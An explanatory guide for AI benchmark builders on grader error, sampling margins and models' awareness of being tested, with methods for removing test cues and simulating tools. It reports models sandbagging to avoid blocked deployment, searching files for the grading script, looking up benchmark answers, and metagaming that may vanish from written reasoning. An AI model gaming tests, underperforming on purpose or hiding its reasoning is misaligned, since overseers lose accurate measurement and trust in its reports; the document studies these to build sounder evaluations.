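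The adjustment uses the formula above with $a$ at 68% and $b$ at zero. It assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch and that they reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. With only 47 human patches, the true value of $a$ could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, so an adjusted rate of 50% could be between 42% and 62%. METR acknowledges that its error margins leave out this uncertainty.

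The maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This is some evidence that the tests rarely rejected patches the maintainers would have accepted. However, METR did not choose these patches at random, and even a random sample of that size would be compatible with a rate as high as 19%.

The gap ranged from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the difference may reflect that person's standards as much as the project's.

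Changing the grader may also change which model looks better. METR estimated the length of task, measured in human working time, that each model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-5 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4 when tests graded the work (39 minutes to 35), but behind when maintainers did (two minutes to four). These estimates are rough, but they fit METR's finding that GPT-5 wrote lower-quality code than Anthropic's models.

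METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their patches after a review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. A builder could test whether feedback helps by sending the maintainers' comments back to the agent and grading the second version. All five models are now at least a year old, so the size of the gap may have changed, but tests still miss faults they weren't written to check.

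### Errors in model judges

Model judges make expert-style grading affordable, but they grade some models less accurately than others. GDPval's automated grader, for example, was less reliable on capable OpenAI models. Lenient judges inflate scores most when success is rare. In Remote Labor Index, human evaluators passed 6.3% of GPT-5.5's projects, while an AI judge passed 17.9%. The judge must therefore have passed at least 12% of the projects that the humans failed. For a model that succeeded 90% of the time, the same leniency would add only about one point to the score, instead of almost 12.

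A judge that works well at first may become less reliable as developers train models against it. Scale Labs warns that when a developer trains a model on a judge's rubric scores, the scores can keep rising while the quality of the work declines. Publishing a benchmark's rubric and judge makes such training possible, so the builder should compare the judge's grades with those of human experts again whenever a new model takes the lead.

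Some precautions are easy to take. The builder can hide the model's name, swap the order of the two outputs in a comparison, and use judges from more than one company. The judge should also get the files and tool results, because access to them helped RealClawBench's auditor.

### Sampling error

Even a perfect grader leaves some uncertainty, because a different set of tasks would have given a different score. For $n$ independent tasks and a success rate of $p$, the 95% margin of error is about

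$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Meta's Harvest has 132 tasks. At a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/132), or about ±8.5 points. Halving it would take four times as many tasks. Running each task three times reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts, but it narrows the margin less than tripling the number of tasks would.

To compare two agents, the builder should run both on the same tasks and look at the tasks where their results differ. Suppose that both agents solve 57 of the 132 tasks, both fail another 57, agent A alone solves 14 and agent B alone solves 4. A leads by ten tasks, or 7.6 points. If the agents had worked on separate sets of 132 tasks, the margin on that difference would be about ±12 points, and the lead could easily be chance. With the same tasks, the standard error is

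$$\frac{1}{132}\sqrt{14 + 4 - \frac{(14-4)^2}{132}} \approx 3.1 \text{ points}$$

The margin is then about ±6.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for A's lead.

Pairing helps most when two agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, as they usually do when some tasks are much harder than others. Pairing would not help if their results were unrelated. The same method can compare two graders, as METR did with test results and maintainers' verdicts on the same patches. METR's 2.7-point standard error may still be slightly too small, because the calculation treats patches from different models as independent even when they address the same issue.

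Adding tasks doesn't reduce grader error. In the example with a true success rate of 90% and a score of 63.5%, grader error lowers the score by 26.5 points. With 132 tasks, the sampling margin is about ±8 points. Quadrupling the number of tasks would cut that margin to ±4 but wouldn't change the 26.5-point error. A builder in that position should pay for experts to review the rejected work before paying for more tasks.

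## Finding and removing the signs that a task is a test

A model may recognise a test even when the tasks are sound and the grader is fair. This can happen with tasks taken from real work too, because converting them into a test leaves cues.

### Real tasks can still look like tests

In their June 2026 study of deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues measured how easily a model can tell tests from ordinary use. GPT-5.2 produced all the replies and agent runs, and a separate copy of GPT-5.2 labelled each transcript as an evaluation or as ordinary traffic. It labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. It gave the same label to all of the roughly 3,000 runs on SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real bug reports.

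The detector also flagged 99.5% of 809 runs on MonorepoBench. Williams and colleagues describe MonorepoBench only as a private agentic coding evaluation, so SWE-bench is the clearer example of real work that looks like a test. The MonorepoBench result suggests only that keeping a test private doesn't stop a model from recognising it.

The detector's reasoning pointed mostly to obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called `solution.py`. Its false alarms in real conversations largely involved people informally testing the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

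This comparison probably makes detection look easier than it is. The real conversations came from ChatGPT, so the detector compared coding tasks with ordinary chats. It may have flagged some runs partly because people seldom repair a large codebase in a chat window.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, including real coding sessions. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random test transcript a higher "evaluation" rating than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

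In a separate experiment, six models judged real sessions, mostly from coding agents, and on average answered "evaluation" about half the time. The false-alarm rate for coding work is therefore probably much higher than 5.4%.

The earlier standard result comes from Needham and colleagues (2025), who tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to Li and colleagues, the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' work. The two studies used different transcripts, so the similar scores aren't evidence that models have stopped improving at recognizing tests.

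*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a real request isn't enough to make a test look real. The researchers took the first message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions and had a language model simulate the rest of the session, including the tools. The model under test then compared each simulated session with the real one and chose the more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the simulated session half the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 chose it less than 20% of the time, even with the better of two methods for making the simulation realistic. Both sessions began with the same request, so the models must have told them apart by what followed.

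### What a model recognises and what it thinks about

A detector's label shows that a model can recognise a test when somebody asks. The model might never consider the question while it is working. It might also think a great deal about how someone will grade its work without ever saying that it is in a test. Williams and colleagues therefore measured three things separately:

| Material | Labelled an evaluation when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
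|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |
| AIME (mathematics competition) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |

The second column of percentages counts only runs in which the model reasons that someone is testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. So the zeros for SWE-bench and MonorepoBench don't show that the model thought these tasks were ordinary work.

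The last column measures *metagaming*, the term *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) uses for a model's reasoning about rewards, graders or monitors that aren't part of the situation described to it. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. For instance, a model may reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code. This counts as metagaming even if the model doesn't decide whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and even if it is wrong about what the grader rewards.

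OpenAI studied a part of o3's training that came before any safety training. As the model practised difficult tasks, metagaming increased on both capability and alignment tests. Explicit awareness of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% on those tests and stayed at zero on the capability tests. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

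A builder who searches capability runs for phrases like "this is a test" could therefore get no matches even when the runs contain a lot of reasoning about the grader. During training, the model also increasingly used strange terms, such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", for whoever or whatever was judging it. The researchers found these terms only after extensive manual reading.

Actions are sometimes easier to search for. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about his experience of building such tests, Hobbhahn says that a late version of the model from this training run regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it, using names such as `grader.py`. A builder can look for similar commands in the trajectories, and should make sure that the grader isn't among the files the model can search.

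A model may also continue metagaming after it stops mentioning it in its written reasoning. In one of OpenAI's alignment tests, the share of runs with visible metagaming fell from 54.9% late in this training to 2.7% in the released model, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. The researchers are still working on a way to tell which happened.

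We can't infer one kind of evaluation awareness from another. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Nayan, Kumar and colleagues compared several measures across open models, and only one of 15 correlations between the measures was statistically significant. A builder who reports a single "awareness score" should therefore say exactly what it measures.

### Does awareness change capability scores?

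Good evidence shows that models behave differently in alignment tests when they are aware of being tested. Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which a model's covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed its thoughts about being evaluated and decreased when they inserted such thoughts. There is little evidence about capability scores, and none of it measures how much awareness raises or lowers scores on an ordinary test built from real work.

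The closest evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who had a model read GPT-5.2's reasoning and actions and rate from 0 to 100 how much metagaming had affected GPT-5.2's decisions. The average rating was 9.5 for SWE-bench and 6.5 for MonorepoBench, compared with 0.08 for real conversations. If the SWE-bench runs without metagaming counted as zero, the average for the runs with it was about 33. This suggests a moderate effect on GPT-5.2's actions in those runs, but the rating is another model's judgment, and it doesn't show whether any run's pass or fail result would have been different without metagaming.

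If a model acts differently because it recognizes a test, its score could rise, whether it checks its work more carefully or just tries to pass the hidden tests. Its score could also fall if it wastes effort looking for a grader it can't reach.

Even a small effect could matter when leading models have similar scores. Reasoning about the grader appeared in 29% of SWE-bench runs. If it turned a failure into a success in a tenth of those runs, the score would rise by 2.9 points. The one tenth is hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real figure.

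Knowing it is being tested can lower a model's score when the model has a reason to fail. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model learns from the scenario that it is being evaluated and that a high score on a set of questions will block its deployment. The released o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of runs, up from 1.7% in the version before its final training. But an ordinary coding task gives the model no such reason to fail.

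A model that knows it is being tested can also raise its score by cheating. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of web research, as a case of a model exploiting its knowledge that the task was an evaluation. When a model cheats this way successfully, it has looked up the answers. This is contamination by lookup, and the builder can deal with it by blocking access to the answers.

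A builder could measure how awareness of being tested affects an agent by running it twice on the same tasks and changing only the cues. Removing cues from one version is risky, because the agent may also need a cue, such as an instruction about file names, to know what the grader expects. The builder would get a cleaner comparison by leaving the original text intact and adding a sentence to one version saying that the task is part of a benchmark.

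The other version needs a control sentence of similar length and seriousness. Nayan and colleagues sent harmful requests to 35 open models, which complied 18.0% of the time. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it added that the situation was real. The two additions implied opposite things about whether this was a test, but had almost the same effect. Without a control, a builder might attribute to awareness of being tested an effect that any serious sentence would have.

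Such an experiment needs many tasks. If the two versions give different results on 20% of $n$ tasks, and the average effect is small, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.20}{n}}$$

Detecting an effect of three percentage points takes about 850 tasks. The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731, so it could detect an effect of four points but not of one or two. The experiment would measure how the model behaves when it is told that a task is a test, which may differ from how it behaves when it works this out itself.

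It would be easier to compare runs where the model's reasoning happened to mention the grader with runs where it didn't, but the comparison would be misleading. Hidden tests may come up in the reasoning because the model is stuck, and then the difficulty of the task would explain both the mention and the failure.

### Where cues enter and how to repair them

Some cues are in the task itself, and others are in the files, tools and instructions around it. The file name `solution.py` and the announcement about grading come from real evaluations, but the other examples in this table are illustrations.

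| Cue | Example | Repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders about the output | "Write your answer to `solution.py`" | Let the harness collect whatever files the agent changed | The grader has to accept work in different places and forms |
| Exam-like wording | A numbered question with a list of rules | Restore the user's own words | The request is vaguer, so the grader may reject more valid answers |
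| Announcement of grading | "We will also grade your final message" | Ask for a covering note, as a client would | Someone has to check that the new wording asks for the same work |
| Tidy request | One paragraph that contains every requirement | Leave some details in emails, files or earlier messages | A failure may mean that the agent didn't look, not that it lacked the skill |
| Odd paths and names | `/eval/task_017/`, `person1@example.com` | Use plausible invented names consistently | People have to check for private details and clashes with real names |
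| Missing history | A five-year-old project with a single commit | Keep the commits from before the task and delete later ones | The builder has to search more material for leaked answers |
| Dead services | An internal search tool that always returns an error | Supply a working substitute | Each substitute takes work and may behave differently from the original |
| Unfamiliar harness | A few generic tools and no product instructions | Run the agent in the real product's harness | The score depends on that product and may change when it does |

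The statement that the work will be graded comes from GDPval, and models differed on how strongly it indicated a test. Li and colleagues showed three models a task that included this statement and asked for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the statement as decisive evidence of an evaluation. GPT-5.4 judged the request practical because people also review work in real offices.

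Format is a good place to start, since many detectors seem to rely on it. Nayan and colleagues tested how well 37 open models could identify evaluations from chat transcripts, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714. They then used a set of prompts in which some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat, and the best score fell to 0.622. Two models that had done fairly well dropped to about the level of guessing because they labeled almost anything in benchmark format an evaluation.

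*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reaches a similar conclusion about *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured formats typical of benchmarks and did not generalize to free-form prompts. Changing a test's layout and wording may therefore be enough to remove the cues that weaker detectors use, but the strongest commercial models may notice much more.

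Builders can leave some suspicious features in a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between test awareness caused by the task and test awareness caused by the environment. If people bring the same tasks to the model in real use, the tasks will make it equally suspicious there, so its behaviour in the test is still representative. A real user might well paste in an exam question, for example. But if a search tool works for every real user and fails in the test, the builder has introduced a difference between the test and real use.

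Hobbhahn found that models are sometimes confused about the current date and take a correct one as a sign that the situation is fake. His team also had to change a scenario about a model's successor because the model, from OpenAI's o4-mini series, refused to believe that a model called o4 existed. Changing the story to fit a false belief may make sense when the aim is to see how a model behaves while it believes the story. But a capability test should usually keep the true date, since the model will also encounter it when working with real users.

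Some cues are worth keeping. A security test should state which systems the agent may attack, even if no real attacker would receive such a list, because containment matters more than realism. A coding task may have to name a function that the tests call. After any repair, the builder should rerun the checks on the grader, because a change that makes a request more natural can also make it impossible to satisfy.

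Hobbhahn says that building good tests now takes his team much longer because it includes a phase of convincing the model that it isn't being tested. For a capability test, a builder with limited time should probably fix the cues that also make the task unlike real work, such as missing files and broken tools. Those repairs improve the test even if the model's awareness of being tested doesn't affect the score.

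### Imitating the tools

Dead services are among the hardest cues to repair, because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session. When Williams and colleagues replayed OpenAI employees' Codex sessions, the language model that imitated the tools, called the *tool simulator*, had four aids:

1. **The original session.** If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result. For a similar call, it can adapt the old result. It can also reproduce failures, such as a service that was briefly unavailable.
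2. **The code from that time.** The simulator has a copy of the codebase as it stood at the start, including files that the developer hadn't yet added to version control. When a command doesn't need the network or anything else outside the copy, the simulator can run it and return the true result.
3. **A database of past calls and results.** The simulator can look up what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
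4. **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can check what a live service contains without being able to change it.

To test the result, Williams and colleagues showed a detector based on GPT-5.4 the start of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, in random order. The detector had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid the researchers tested separately also helped.

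Over eight rounds, AI agents rewrote the simulator's instructions to fool the detector and the detector's instructions to catch the simulator. Even so, the result shows only that this detector couldn't tell the simulated versions from the real ones. GPT-5.5 acted as the agent in the simulated versions and GPT-5.4 in the real ones, so the detector was also comparing two agents. If GPT-5.5's work looked more convincing, that could have hidden some flaws in the simulation.

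The method also needs unusually good records. The researchers used only sessions for which they had the complete state of the code. An outside evaluator rebuilding a workspace from a log would have to do without the second aid or use a partly invented copy of the workspace. The first of the two aids becomes less useful as the new agent's actions diverge from the old agent's, which may happen often with a much stronger model.

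A capability test needs two further precautions. The simulator has access to the original session, which may contain the solution, so the builder has to check that the simulator doesn't reveal any of the solution to the agent. For instance, it might show the agent a file that the earlier agent had already repaired. The simulator also shouldn't decide whether the finished work succeeds. If the agent runs the project's tests and the simulator makes up a passing result without running them, the agent may stop too early. The grader should run the finished code in a real environment.

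### Borrowing more of the real session

An agent sees more than simulated results, because a product such as Claude Code also supplies long instructions, tool descriptions and regular reminders. Ahlqvist and colleagues built a system called DISH that runs the model inside the real harness and intercepts its messages, so the evaluator still controls what the model sees. They tried it on invented coding scenarios that test for misbehaviour.

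When simulated sessions were compared with real transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the simulated session more realistic 9% of the time without a real harness and 21% of the time with one. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 0.1% to 3%. The gains for three other models were too small to rule out chance. A real harness therefore helps, but the newest models still recognised almost all of these scenarios as simulated.

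Their second method uses more computing time on each step. Before the simulator acts, a copy of the model under test criticises the planned action and suggests how to make it more realistic. The simulator revises the action, and the copy picks the better version. The most thorough variant that they tested on all four models raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 10% to 26% and Opus 4.8's from 2% to 7%. It took about as much computing time as running the original simulation for almost eight times as many turns.

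The scenarios also drifted from what they were supposed to test. GPT-5.5's scenarios fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a 0-to-1 scale of how well they kept to their purpose. Such drift would be worse in a capability test, because the reference outcome and the grader might no longer fit the task. A builder could use the method to revise a simulated user's tone or the text of background emails, but should keep the requirements fixed.

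LURE, a method by Ivanov and Africa (2026), replays an agent's recorded work from a real session and adds the test request at the end, so the model sees a long, genuine history first. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that this makes evaluations nearly as realistic as genuine user conversations. For a capability test, the added request would have to suit the project and the user in the recording. An unrelated puzzle after 40 messages about a payroll program would itself be a sign of a test. The builder would also need the files that the recorded agent had been working on, or the new agent couldn't do the job.

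Another drawback of a borrowed history is that it contains a different model's writing. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote the replies explained 11% of the variation in how test-like real sessions seemed. Every judge found sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural. Replacing up to nine of the most recent messages with the judge's own writing didn't remove the differences. Builders should therefore compare their tests with real sessions from the same model or one that writes similarly. Otherwise the detector may respond to the model's style instead of the builder's cues.

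### Why most flags in real traffic are wrong

A detector that catches nearly every test can still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the conversations a model handles is a test, and that the detector flags 99.5% of tests and 5.4% of real conversations. Out of a million conversations, 1,000 are tests, and the detector flags 995 of them. It also flags about 53,900 of the 999,000 real ones. The share of flags that are right is

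$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.995}{0.001 \times 0.995 + 0.999 \times 0.054} \approx 1.8\%$$

If half the conversations were tests, as in many research datasets, the same detector would be right 95% of the time. For coding sessions, the false-alarm rate may be closer to 50%, as it was in the sessions Li and colleagues used. At that rate, if one session in 1,000 were a test, only about 0.2% of flags would be right.

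A model that worked harder whenever a task looked like a test would also work harder for the tens of thousands of real users whose requests look like tests. Its test score would be a fair guide to what those users get and would mislead only about the others. The builder can estimate how many others there are by running the detector on real traffic.

The calculation also gives the builder a sensible target, which is for the detector to flag test tasks about as often as real requests of the same kind. The detector will always flag some real conversations, because some people bring exam questions and tidy specifications to a model. Williams and colleagues came close to the target with replayed conversations, of which 5.1% were flagged, against 5.4% of real ones.

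### When the detector is weaker than the model

A low detection rate may mean only that the detector wasn't good enough. Li and colleagues tested model families from three companies, and in each family the newest model was the best at spotting evaluations. Among Anthropic's models, scores rose from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, though Haiku is also a smaller model.

Ahlqvist and colleagues found a much larger gap when each model compared a simulated session of its own with a real transcript. Haiku 4.5 judged the simulated session more realistic 66% of the time, compared with 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7. The sessions differed somewhat, because each model had taken part in its own. Still, a builder who checked the scenarios only with Haiku would have concluded that they were convincing, and might then have used them to test a model that recognized nearly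 all of them as simulated.

How often a model appears to recognize a test also depends on how the question is worded. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether transcripts from SWE-bench and GDPval came from a benchmark or from real use, and it chose the benchmark at least 89% of the time. When they asked whether the motivation was to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance, it chose measurement at most 5% of the time. The two answers are compatible because a benchmark can contain practical tasks, but a builder who asked only the second question would think the test was almost undetectable.

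A careful check therefore has several steps:

1. Collect real sessions with the same kind of work, the same harness and, if possible, the same model.
2. Have the strongest available model judge both sets in a fresh conversation, using several differently worded questions. Include the model under test as a judge too.
3. Try the questions on a small part of the material, choose the ones that separate tests from real sessions best, and apply them to the rest. Li and colleagues chose up to five questions for each model in this way.
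4. Ask for reasons, and group them by cue. Repair the cues that appear often in the tests and seldom in real sessions.
5. Repeat the check with a detector that played no part in the repairs.

The last step guards against repairs that work against only one detector. If a builder rewrites the tasks until GPT-5.4 stops recognizing them as tests, the remaining cues will be the ones GPT-5.4 misses, and a stronger model may still use them. Hobbhahn also worries that any method of reducing a model's awareness of being tested may only make that awareness less visible.

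Asking a model whether a task is a test also works only if the model answers honestly. Li and colleagues point out that neither they nor earlier researchers tested whether a model might recognise an evaluation and deny it. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look there for signs that it recognises a test, though they have to check that they aren't just detecting benchmark formatting. Outside evaluators of commercial models usually don't have that access.

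Anyone who claims that a test looks real should therefore say which model served as the detector and when the check was run. OpenAI's study used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which are no longer the company's strongest models. Builders who keep their test transcripts and a matching set of real ones can repeat the check with each new model without rerunning the test.
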